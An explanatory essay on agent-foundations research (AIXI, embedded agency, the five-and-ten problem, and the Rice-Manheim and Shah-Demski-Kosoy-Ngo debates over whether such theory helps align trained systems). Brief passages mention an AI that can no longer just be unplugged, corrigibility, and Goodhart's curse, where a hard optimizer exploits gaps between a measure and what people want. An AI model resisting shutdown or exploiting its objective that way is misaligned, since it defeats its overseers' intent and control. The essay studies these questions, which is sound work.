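# Practical usefulness and conceptual clarity as standards for judging theories of agency

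## What theories of agency are and how they can be judged

Agent theory, which many of its practitioners call agent foundations, is the attempt to describe in general and usually mathematical terms what agents are and how they reason and act. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or perhaps a highly capable future machine. The work draws on decision theory, probability, logic and the theory of computation, and consists mostly of definitions, proofs and puzzle cases, with few experiments. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, think nobody can safely build very capable machines without such a theory. Others in the field doubt it will ever be relevant to a real machine. Much of their disagreement is about what would count as success.

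### Idealized agents

Theorists usually start from an idealized agent, a model that leaves out some of the limits of real agents, for instance by granting unlimited computation or a sharp boundary between agent and world. The most familiar one is the expected utility maximizer. It has a set of actions, a probability for every outcome given every action, and a number (the utility) for how much it values each outcome. For each action a it computes

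EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum running over all outcomes o, and it takes the action with the highest total. Given a choice between four dollars for certain and a coin toss for ten, an agent that values money in proportion to the amount compares 4 with 0.5 × 10 = 5 and takes the toss.

The usual defence of this rule is a family of results called coherence theorems, which link departures from the rule to some plain defect in the agent's choices, often a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a cent for each trade up. After three trades, they hold the fruit they started with and have lost three cents. A similar test applies to beliefs. Someone who assigns a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain will think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it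 doesn't. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and always pay $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about preferences in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of whatever the gambles have in common will choose as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The words "as if" are needed because the theorem concerns only the pattern of choices and leaves open what process produces it.

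The rule "maximize expected utility" also leaves open where the probabilities come from. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the research agenda of a Californian nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out that the rule is incomplete because it does not specify which possible worlds the agent considers or how likely each one is at the outset.

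AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, fills both gaps. At each turn, AIXI acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. To choose an action, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far in response to its actions. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth and a 20-bit program for about a millionth. This weighting strongly favors simple explanations. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting, assuming it will choose equally well at every later turn.

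AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it exactly, however fast. It serves as a definition of ideal behaviour under uncertainty. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as an intended "formal gold standard" for artificial general intelligence.

### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe two characters in *Embedded Agency* to show what such models leave out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. AIXI is an exact account of an agent like Alexei. No comparable account of Emmy exists. The study of embedded agency is the search for one that explains how agents work when they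 are part of their environment, smaller than it, made of the same stuff, and able to reason about and alter themselves.

Several of the usual simplifications fail for Emmy. One is logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. A textbook probabilistic reasoner may be unsure which machine is in the box, but once it knows the machine, it also knows which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner can have the full blueprint and still not know which chute, because tracing the ball's path would take too long. Emmy also loses the protection against Dutch books. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who has worked out more of the consequences of an agent's beliefs can offer it bets that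 it will accept and is certain to lose.

The assumption of a fixed boundary between agent and environment also fails for physical machines. AIXI affects its environment only through its chosen outputs, and nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search program had to make an oscillator. The search turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. That solution would not have existed on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Copies also blur the boundary. If two robots run the same code and face the same choice, it is unclear whether each decides for itself alone or for both.

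Demski and Garrabrant also discuss reasoning about oneself, mainly through the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If the program finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, the agent takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the five, even though the procedure looks safe.

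The reason is that the agent can prove the sentence P, "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the five. The claim that the agent takes the ten would then be false, and standard logic counts an "if" sentence with a false first half as true, so P would be true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that *if* P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove this much about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So the agent proves P and takes the five dollars instead of the ten.

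Demski and Garrabrant worry that a standard way of thinking about "what would happen if I did otherwise" fails in almost the simplest possible case. They do not expect real machines to make mistakes like this with banknotes.

The obvious repair to AIXI is to let it treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this variant and found that, for some sequences of actions, its predictions fail to converge even in an environment that only echoes each action back. They also found that a standard rescaling of its probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. The failures occur on sequences that an adversary would pick, and nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce them.

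Researchers sort the problems of embedded agency in slightly different ways. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), for instance, files logical uncertainty under world-models. The main questions are these:

- Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would follow from each thing it could do, including the things it will not do?
- Logical uncertainty: how should it assign probabilities to claims that its beliefs already settle but that would take too long to check?
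- Embedded world-models: how can it model a world that is larger than itself and contains it?
- Robust delegation: how can it hand its goals to a more capable successor and rely on the result?
- Subsystem alignment: how can it keep its own parts from working at cross purposes?

### From MIRI's agenda to deep learning

MIRI made these problems part of a safety programme, but it did not discover them. Orseau and Ring had already studied agents embedded in their environments in 2011 and 2012, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts. The agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote in December 2014 had branches on tolerating errors, specifying values, and "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD). The HRAD branch concerned architectures that would dependably pursue a given set of objectives even in situations their programmers never envisioned. HRAD then became the usual name for MIRI's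 agent theory in general. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, use the name for all five questions above and set out four cases that people have made for the work.

Soares and Fallenstein used a comparison with chess to argue for doing theory early. Nobody can search the full tree of possible games, but Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess in terms of trees and backtracking gave programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. They wanted their agenda to provide such concepts for general intelligence. They conceded that application had come before theory in many fields, and claimed only that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

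Meanwhile, AI turned to deep learning, in which engineers set up a large network of simple numerical units and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down the system's beliefs or its utility function. Deep learning became the dominant method in image recognition after 2012, reached the top level of play in the board game Go in 2016, and later produced large language models. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, which was to take about half of the institute's research time. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the older agenda was titled "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from the new one.

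A year later Dewey, who led technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, reported that he had looked for cases in which this style of theory had helped with an actual AI system and found none (*My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, 2017). He named AIXI as a particularly strong example of related work that did not seem to have been applicable. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making. Work on such theories has continued. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds an account of learning among several agents on an embedded version of the Bayesian agent, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of forum posts, lists events on the subject at CMU in 2025 and 2026.

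### Three standards

The practical question is how to judge theories about idealized agents when the machines that matter are trained systems, meaning AI systems produced by machine learning rather than specified by hand from a theory. People in the debate use at least three standards, often without naming them.

Under the clarity standard, a theory succeeds if it resolves confusions, sharpens concepts or unifies problems that had seemed separate. MIRI calls such work deconfusion. Demski and Garrabrant take roughly this view when they compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose programmer colleague complains that nobody would ever run the abstract model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people do run.

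Under the prediction standard, a theory succeeds if people can use it to correctly predict what trained systems will do or contain. Under the design standard, it succeeds if it changes how somebody builds, trains or checks a system, and the system is better as a result. Together, these are the usefulness standards. Dewey applied both when he looked for theories that had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or design a real system.

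Usefulness standards are more demanding when a theory has to cover more systems. Rice and Manheim, elaborating a distinction of Demski's, observe that a theory for building safe AI from the ground up needs to work for at least one advanced system, whereas a theory for predicting arbitrary agents has to work for all of them. A forecast about one kind of network has to cover far less than a theory for predicting arbitrary agents.

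The two standards can lead to different judgments, as an invented example shows. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about agents that learn the value of their actions from their own past experience. Such an agent can falsely believe forever that some action is worthless, because the belief keeps it from ever trying the action. If the agent tries every action now and then, at times it cannot predict, it eventually loses the false belief.

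The theorem looks promising by the standard of clarity. It ties the five-and-ten puzzle to the ordinary fact that nobody gets evidence from actions they don't take, and it locates the fault in the source of the agent's beliefs about those actions. A critic could still object on grounds of clarity, without training a network. Demski and Garrabrant discuss random trials of this kind, which they call epsilon-exploration, and describe a case the trials get wrong. A would-be security guard faces an interviewer who reads character perfectly. A one-off, unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so the guard would learn from it that stealing is worthwhile, but a settled disposition to steal would keep him from being hired. The theorem may therefore resolve the five-and-ten puzzle but not this related one.

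Applying the prediction standard requires testing the theorem on a trained system. For example, networks might learn by trial and reward to press one of two buttons, worth 5 and 10 points. The theorem, together with some assumptions about how networks learn, might imply that about a third of the networks will stay with the 5-point button permanently if the random presses stop after the first hundred rounds. A researcher could then train 300 networks and count how many do. The theory passes if the count is roughly a hundred and fails if it is three, however illuminating the proof. After a failure, the theory's defenders may fairly blame the added assumptions.

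The count hardly matters for the design standard. An engineer who has read the proof keeps the random presses going to the end of training, makes sure the network cannot anticipate them, and compares the results with the old method on the same computing budget. Higher scores count as a success even if "about a third" was badly wrong. However, engineers used random exploration long before this imaginary theorem. If they would have made the change anyway, the theory did not guide the design and gets no credit for the higher scores.

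Which of these standards do researchers, critics and funders apply when they decide what to work on or fund? And is one of them the right one, or does that depend on how a person expects AI to develop? It may depend on whether they expect a capability jump, a rise in AI ability so large or fast that evidence from earlier systems may no longer apply. Someone who expects a jump has a reason to care less about a theory's record on present networks and more about concepts that hold for agents in general, while someone who expects steady progress can test a theory on each generation of systems and drop it if it keeps failing. But the expectation may not settle the choice of standard, since a person could expect a jump and still doubt that the theory will describe the systems that follow.

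## How theory is supposed to reach real systems

People who defend agent theory give different accounts of how it would help with real machines, and a standard that suits one account may be unfair to another. Issa Rice tried to separate these accounts in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), partly because it was unclear what supporters and critics of highly reliable agent design (HRAD) disagreed about. Rice and Manheim later named the four arguments for HRAD: incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

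### Four arguments for the work

Incidental utility is the most modest of the four, because the theory only has to help explain some problem in AI safety. The argument doesn't depend on theory being the best thing to work on, or on AI going badly without it. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that research on decision theory helps people understand how an AI could fail through a flawed decision procedure. Almost any standard will do, since one sharper concept or one better design would count as success. The main objection is that the theory might also make AI more capable and so leave less time for safety work. Rice and Manheim note that Dai gave this as a reason for giving up research on decision theory.

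The deconfusion argument rests on a much stronger claim. Its supporters, who include several people at MIRI, hold that researchers have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they become less confused about agency. The theory has to give AI developers a better grasp of matters such as counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise), and so help them notice, explain and fix safety problems. It does not have to produce exact equations. The argument therefore holds only if a rough understanding of reasoning is enough to make a difference and other research cannot supply that understanding equally well. The argument invites the clarity standard, but it also includes a prediction about later systems, so a theory could clear up a confusion and still do nothing for safety.

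Precise specification requires a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. The designers would know how the agent reasons, and someone trained to look for security flaws could be confident that it was aligned. The theory does not need to explain present neural networks, because the builders may use whatever method it recommends. Demski has written that he expects people will eventually be able to build agents this way. The argument works only if a precise theory exists, somebody finds it before others build advanced AI by different means, and the resulting machine does not cost too much to run. Dewey doubted the last condition. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, seems to doubt the first. A summary of his views that Rice and Manheim cite includes the intuition that the details of good reasoning may be "messy". The design standard fits this argument best.

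The prediction argument requires a precise theory that developers can use to predict roughly what any agent will do, however they built it. The prediction standard is plainly a natural way to judge such a theory. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who defended HRAD with this argument, though they think some critics attributed it to MIRI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that anyone could get such a theory during the critical period when highly capable AI is new. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, does work towards one, and wrote in reply to riceissa that he expects the problem to be "directly solvable". He uses "predictive" in the sense that statistical mechanics is predictive. Physicists can calculate how a gas behaves from the quantum mechanics of its particles only in principle, but they can use statistical mechanics to work out its pressure and temperature in practice.

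A critic therefore needs to know which argument a theorist is making. If a theory wrongly predicts what a trained network will do, that counts against Wentworth's project but matters much less to someone who hopes to build a different kind of machine from scratch.

### One agent or every agent

Rice and Manheim use formal logic to express their contrast between building one system and predicting all of them. If P(x) means that people can understand the advanced AI system x and predict satisfactorily how it will act, precise specification requires ∃x P(x) ("for some x") and prediction requires ∀x P(x) ("for every x"). Demski expected an exact understanding only of agents that people build from the ground up. For agents in general, he hoped to predict the broad features of their behaviour, since nobody can be sure what a learning system will learn on a complex problem.

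One trained network that the theory gets badly wrong is enough to refute the "every" claim. The "at least one" claim is easier to defend and harder to test, because its supporters can respond to any number of such networks by saying that nobody has built the right system yet.

It also leaves a practical gap. Suppose theorists design an agent that they understand completely, while a company trains a more capable network that nobody understands. The theorists have achieved "at least one", but the network is as dangerous as before. Their success protects people only if developers choose to build the agent that the theorists understand.

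The claim about every system faces a mathematical obstacle. Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own mathematical research programme on alignment, told riceissa that the prediction argument looked too ambitious because of Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. For instance, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever output the word "yes". Kosoy concluded that a predictive theory would need at least some constraints on how people design the agent.

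This is less of a problem for the kind of theory Wentworth wants. Statistical mechanics also gives wrong answers for some conceivable arrangements of particles, but physicists find it useful because those arrangements almost never occur. A theory of agents could likewise fail on programs designed to defeat it and still predict the networks that training usually produces. But the theory would then apply to "most agents of a certain kind" rather than "every agent", and the theorist would have to say which kind.

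### A formula for the strong view

riceissa also compressed the dispute into a logical formula. It concerns a strong view, on which HRAD is the most important technical work in alignment and humanity is in serious trouble if too few people do it. Opponents of this view think HRAD much less promising than research that tries to align machine-learning systems directly. On riceissa's analysis, the strong view is correct if

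A and (B or (C and D) or E).

The table gives the five propositions, with one set of answers that makes the strong view true and one that makes it false.

| | Proposition | A supporter | A critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety research on machine learning is not promising | True | True |
| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align advanced AI | True | False |
| C | People can find a precise theory of rationality | False | False |
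| D | People could use a precise theory to help align advanced AI | True | True |
| E | People can find a precise theory that predicts arbitrary agents | False | False |

B stands for the deconfusion argument, C and D together for precise specification, and E for prediction. Incidental utility is left out because it supports a weaker conclusion. For the supporter in the table, B is enough to make the bracket true, and A is also true, so the whole formula is true. For the critic, the bracket is false because B, C and E are all false, and "C and D" needs C to be true.

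The two people in the table disagree only about B, whether an imprecise theory is useful. Both are pessimistic about safety research on machine learning, doubt that anyone will find a precise theory, and think that one would help if it were found. Another critic could reject the strong view by denying A. That person might admire agent theory but think that other research is going well.

riceissa wanted people to find out which part of the formula they disagreed on before arguing further. If A and B are both true, the strong view follows and the other three propositions do not matter. But two people could patiently work out that A is true, B false, C true and D false, and the answer would still depend on E.

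An anonymous commenter objected that the analysis treats theory as if it had to deliver aligned AI by itself, when theory might be the top priority and still be only one of several things people need. The commenter proposed working backwards from the goal. This means assuming all the research that mainstream AI developers will finish anyway by the time they can build AI of human-level generality, then identifying the least additional research that would make it possible to align such a system. In the commenter's view, the best questions to work on now are ones that probably belong to this additional research and that somebody already knows how to tackle. Among those, the commenter preferred questions whose answers would help with the rest of the additional research and would not speed up AI development.

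The objection is good, and it counts against A in particular. Aligning an advanced system might take five pieces of research, four of which companies will complete through ordinary work on machine learning, while the fifth is a theory of how agents reason about themselves. In that case, safety research on machine learning would be promising, so A would be false and the strong view would fail under the formula. But an extra researcher should still work on the missing theory.

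The formula also lacks a proposition that HRAD is a good way of getting the theory. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had criticized HRAD, exposed this gap when he described his own position to riceissa. He was very excited about deconfusion and wanted imprecise theories of rationality and intelligence, so he accepted something like B. But he doubted that precise technical research would lead to them, and he wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. The formula would be true for someone who shared his opinion and also despaired of machine-learning safety, even though that person would reject the research it is meant to justify.

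### How far an imprecise theory reaches

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took part in the same debate, doubted B because MIRI's theories were far removed from any machine. He starts from the observation that people build complicated things by stacking one abstraction on another. A programmer who writes "x + y" in the language Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the machine computes it. In C, the programmer has to remember that a large sum may not fit in its storage space. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when its users have to keep thinking about what lies underneath.

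Shah claimed that people can stack many layers of abstraction only when those layers give extremely precise and accurate predictions. A search engine rests on many such layers, with logic gates near the bottom. People needed logic gates to build it, but they couldn't explain it in terms of logic gates alone. Less precise theories still support conclusions close to their own subject. For example, anyone who knows that bacteria evolve can infer in one step that overusing antibiotics will favor resistant strains, and can explain that inference entirely in terms of evolution.

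As Shah understood MIRI's plan, its HRAD research would produce a theory, AI researchers would use it to change how they do machine learning, and the new methods would lead to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Machine learning is not an abstraction on top of HRAD in the way that Python is on top of machine code, so riceissa calls these steps levels of indirection rather than levels of abstraction. Shah acknowledged the difference but thought that the same principle applied and that the chain from HRAD to AGI was too long.

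*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, reduces his argument to three premises:

- It is very hard to use relatively imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them.
- Real AGI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded rationality.
- Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Shah made the argument with weak confidence. In the usage riceissa adopted, a precise theory can scale to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection and an imprecise one to at most one, so the first premise is true by definition. The dispute is over the other two, which Shah based mostly on his impression of how far MIRI's research was from ordinary machine learning and what sort of theory it was likely to yield. These are judgments about a research programme in progress, and a single result that carried through to a working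 system would weaken them considerably.

Issa Rice's wiki also suggests that Shah may have needed a fourth premise, which is that even a precise theory may not carry over to AI systems built without it. Rice guessed that Demski would deny that the theories must stay imprecise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would deny that imprecise theories are so limited.

Shah explained his alternative with a comparison to biology. He imagined MIRI's supporters telling biologists to study reproductive fitness because it would explain the similarities among animals. Shah agreed that fitness was a fascinating subject, but he thought people who want to understand how antidepressants work do better to study directly what happens when an animal takes one. His complaint was about the best use of researchers' time, so it could apply even to a theory of agency that was true and interesting.

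Ben Pace, another participant, thought this badly undersold evolutionary theory, and said he would bet that natural selection had been revolutionary in the history of medicine. Shah replied that genetics and the mathematics of natural selection probably had been very influential, because they make precise predictions, but he did not think a better account of what makes particular animals fit had achieved much. Pace answered that nobody would have arrived at the mathematics without the general insight, so the insight deserved a good share of the credit. That seems right, and it weakens the comparison, because an imprecise idea with little use of its own may still lead people to a precise theory that is useful.

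Shah objected to imprecise theories of things more than one level away, but not to conceptual work directly about AI safety. For example, people used to say that if an AI became dangerous, somebody could just unplug it. In a comment to riceissa, Shah called it "important and great" that others had cleared up this confusion. The claim about unplugging is only one level away because it concerns the dangerous machine itself, so an imprecise argument can settle it.

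### Replies to Shah

Before he and Rice wrote their paper, Manheim told riceissa that the definition of precision was wrong. He argued that moving up a level always reduces predictive power, even if the theory at the bottom is exact. People can move between levels in physics because they understand the system well enough to know how much precision they lose. In his view, a theory is good to build on if its users can quantify its errors.

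An example with invented numbers illustrates what he had in mind. Suppose one theory is always right to within 2%, and each further step of inference at most triples the error. After two steps, its users know that they are within 18% and can leave a safety margin to match. Suppose a rival theory is usually right to within half a percent, but nobody knows how far off it is the rest of the time or how its errors grow. The rival is usually more accurate, but an engineer two steps away can't rely on it, because there is no way to know how large a safety margin to leave.

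Manheim's own example was economics. The model of people as rational agents is false, but economists can begin to say how false it is, and they can use it to analyze whole markets. He called behavioural economics partly useless because nobody can quantify how its models are wrong, so economists can't use them to work out where a market will settle.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, had pointed out to Shah that some transistors fail, so the simple theory of logic gates is slightly false of any real computer. Computers work anyway because engineers designed the higher layers to tolerate some failures. Shah agreed that known error bounds would make it easier to build several levels on a theory, but he would have been surprised if anyone found useful bounds for mathematical theories of embedded rationality. He pointed to theories of generalization in deep learning, which are meant to predict how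 well a network will do on data it has not seen. As far as he knew in 2020, they gave tight bounds only in special cases that did not include deep learning's main successes.

Manheim's test is better than counting levels because it gives a theorist something definite to produce, an error bound. It does not yet help agent theory, since neither Manheim nor Filan offered such a bound for any theory of agency.

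Demski questioned whether people need precise predictions to be confident that a system is safe. In computer security, he said, engineers don't usually need exact models of attackers, and a system that depends on such a model is less likely to be secure. Engineers want an argument for security that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Agent theory might supply such an argument without predicting an AI's behaviour in detail. Shah answered that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build, because if the theory is about something further from that system, the assumptions are hard to state and nearly impossible to be very confident in.

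In their exchange, Shah proposed that he and Demski disagreed about whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build hierarchies of abstraction on. Shah guessed that there isn't, and Demski agreed that this question was the crux.

Kosoy approached the problem by considering risk. The knowledge an aircraft designer needs depends on what might go wrong: mechanics if the wings may break, chemistry if the fuel may explode, and electromagnetism if lightning may strike. She traced the danger from AI to "Goodhart's curse", in which a system that optimizes hard for a measure of what people want tends to find cases where the measure differs from what they want. Any powerful optimizer can go wrong this way, whatever its hardware, so she thought people need a general theory of rationality to deal with it.

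Kosoy's model for such a theory was the role of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, in cryptography. Cryptographers use complexity theory to work out what guarantees they can hope for and to base the security of many different protocols on a few conjectures, though it does not show them how to write a secure program. These conjectures are unproven, but some have a great deal of evidence behind them. Kosoy remarked that in the 1960s, a sceptic could have called cryptography too messy for theory to help.

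In her comments to riceissa, Kosoy described three ways theory might reach a working system, in order of preference. Ideally, researchers would have a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm meets the definition, or at least solid evidence of the kind cryptographers have. Failing that, they could prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and argue less formally that a practical one resembles it. For example, Q-learning, a method by which a program learns the value of its actions, has been proven to converge. Kosoy knew of no such proof for deep Q-learning, which adapts the method to neural networks, but its inventors designed it by analogy with the original. As a last resort, researchers could rigorously model every way an AI might fail and argue informally that their algorithm avoids all of those failures.

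Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD, because each concerns the system people will eventually build. Kosoy replied that the questions in HRAD are relevant to her programme too. For instance, an account of counterfactuals matters for translating what a user knows into the AI's point of view.

The cryptography example is the strongest reply to Shah's premise that theories of this kind will always be imprecise, because cryptography has precise theory even though it also has to deal with intelligent adversaries. It is a weaker reply to the fourth premise on Issa Rice's wiki, because cryptographers write their protocols to fit the theory, while nobody writes the inside of a trained network. The example therefore gives more support to the hope of building one well-understood system than to the hope of understanding whatever system training produces.

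### Realism about rationality

The argument about levels rests on a disagreement about what kind of thing rationality is. According to Issa Rice's wiki, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for one side of this disagreement in September 2018. He compared momentum with reproductive fitness. Physicists can define momentum with exact equations and prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, think that intelligence and reasoning are more like momentum.

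This view makes several other ideas seem natural, such as that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they cause no visible harm. Ngo was sceptical of these ideas, though he did not say they were all false, because intelligence is very messy in humans and animals, and also in neural networks, the closest copy anyone had made. People do well in everyday life by treating each other as agents with beliefs and goals. Ngo wondered what happens when theorists extend that model to minds far beyond the human. It could work except in extreme cases, as Newton's physics does in place of relativity, or it could be like a caveman using his sense of how objects move to reason about outer space.

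Kosoy thought the example of fitness supported the other side. Biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models, and fitness is the expected number of an organism's descendants. A theory can also be simple even when the things it describes are complex. A general theory of planets can describe which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely without giving a neat equation for the coastline of Africa. In the same way, a theory of intelligence could describe the space of possible minds without describing any particular brain.

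Ngo replied that it is just as easy to define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, and that such a definition does not explain how anything intelligent works. Mathematical models of evolution are true, he said, but they "don't help you build better birds". Kosoy answered that someone who wanted to build something like a bird from scratch might well need a general theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves. Which of them is right depends on whether alignment is more like altering a bird or making one. Training a network partly resembles both, because engineers choose the procedure and the data but then have to deal with a system whose details they did not specify.

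Demski denied that realism about rationality was his crux. He placed himself closer to the view that rationality is like fitness, but said that not much depended on this. Evolutionary biologists consider fitness very important and don't seem to care much exactly how real the abstraction is. He also observed that astronomy has few uses in industry while the much messier science behind medicine has many, so precision doesn't guarantee practical value. The question that mattered to him was whether a theory of rationality would apply to building intelligent machines. He suspected that the disagreement would have been better captured by a contrast between momentum and the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present. He also thought it quite plausible that Ngo's essay had made the debate worse by persuading people that they had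 found the crux.

Ngo largely accepted the criticism and restated his point in 2020. He now thought the core disagreement was how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. Fitness is a good concept, but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and he doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children. Einstein, by contrast, learned a great deal by thinking about the limit of increasing speed. Ngo saw AIXI and much of MIRI's work as following Einstein's method, which he expected to fail for intelligence. He thought people should study how intelligence works in actual cases and look for the general theory there.

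The restatement is more useful than the original contrast because it lets people check whether a particular result about an idealized agent still holds, at least roughly, once the agent has limited time and memory. Demski partly agreed with Ngo about the limit, but objected to his treatment of logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction dealt with agents that have limited computing resources, and Demski saw it as bringing rationality closer to what a real reasoner can do. He admitted that it still needed massive computing power, because MIRI's approach was to start with ideal rationality and "drag it down to Earth". Ngo replied that this would not get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski countered that the starting point, Bayesian decision theory, was already fairly useful for handling gambles and for statistics.

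Ngo has since changed his mind. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview with Filan, he mentioned the hope that people would come to have a precise concept of intelligence, as they had with energy. He noted that the industrial revolution enormously increased the ability to harness energy at a time when nobody had a precise concept of it. By 2025, in a discussion of agent foundations on LessWrong, he endorsed something very close to what he used to call rationality realism, and wanted people to treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He had moved towards C, the proposition that people can find a precise theory. Someone could accept C and still doubt D, because a precise theory of rationality might exist but not help anyone align a network that was trained without it.

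## How the clarity standard works and what passes it

Clarity can be judged by a procedure rather than by taste. The theorist starts with a puzzle to which accepted concepts give contradictory answers or none. She then writes down what a solution would have to do, finds something that does it (usually a mathematical object), and checks whether this resolves the original puzzle.

### Deconfusion

In an update on MIRI's research, Nate Soares (2018) defined deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused.

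Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century theory of infinite sets removes the problem. Cantor counted two sets as the same size if their members pair off with none left over. Pairing 0 with 8, 1 with 9, 2 with 10 and so on shows that there are as many whole numbers from 8 upwards as from 0 upwards, so eight extra members make no difference to the size. The child's argument goes wrong when it subtracts, because subtracting one infinite quantity from an equal one has no single answer. Taking all the whole numbers away from the whole numbers leaves nothing, but taking away only the even ones, which are just as numerous, leaves infinitely many.

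Soares stressed that people can pass this sort of understanding on to others. He was a worse mathematician than Cantor, but by the age of twenty he could use Cantor's concepts. Michael Faraday recorded what he knew about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in three lines that other physicists could use. So one sign of success is that people who learn a concept stop making the old mistakes. Soares thought this had happened with AI risk. In 1998, he wrote, serious people said that the economy was already superintelligent, or that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could avoid those mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

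He also listed conceptual progress to which he thought MIRI had contributed, including logical induction, timeless decision theory and its successors, and early statements of problems such as corrigibility (how to build an AI that accepts correction). He acknowledged that this history of success was his own assessment.

### What the clarity is for

In 2018, MIRI's researchers wanted clarity because they expected it to be useful later, whereas many mathematicians and philosophers want it for its own sake. Soares wrote that solving the problems of embedded agency would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AI, but would give future developers a clear view of the task. He said that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's later theory of choice), and aren't meant to.

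He illustrated the idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, in which people try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. They study questions such as how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth. Nobody plans to travel by cannonball, but people who can't answer that question don't understand orbits well enough to aim a rocket. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), an earlier essay with the same analogy, discusses the common question of what bad thing happens to the rocket without calculus, such as whether the pilot will fail to add up tiny vectors fast enough during a course correction. The essay compares this to asking which disaster a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent, and denies that anyone at MIRI had a specific disaster in mind.

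The analogy explains why such work might look useless while it is going well, but it is not evidence that the work will succeed. Readers already know that Newton's mechanics exists and is what the characters need, whereas nobody knows whether any theory of agency plays the same role.

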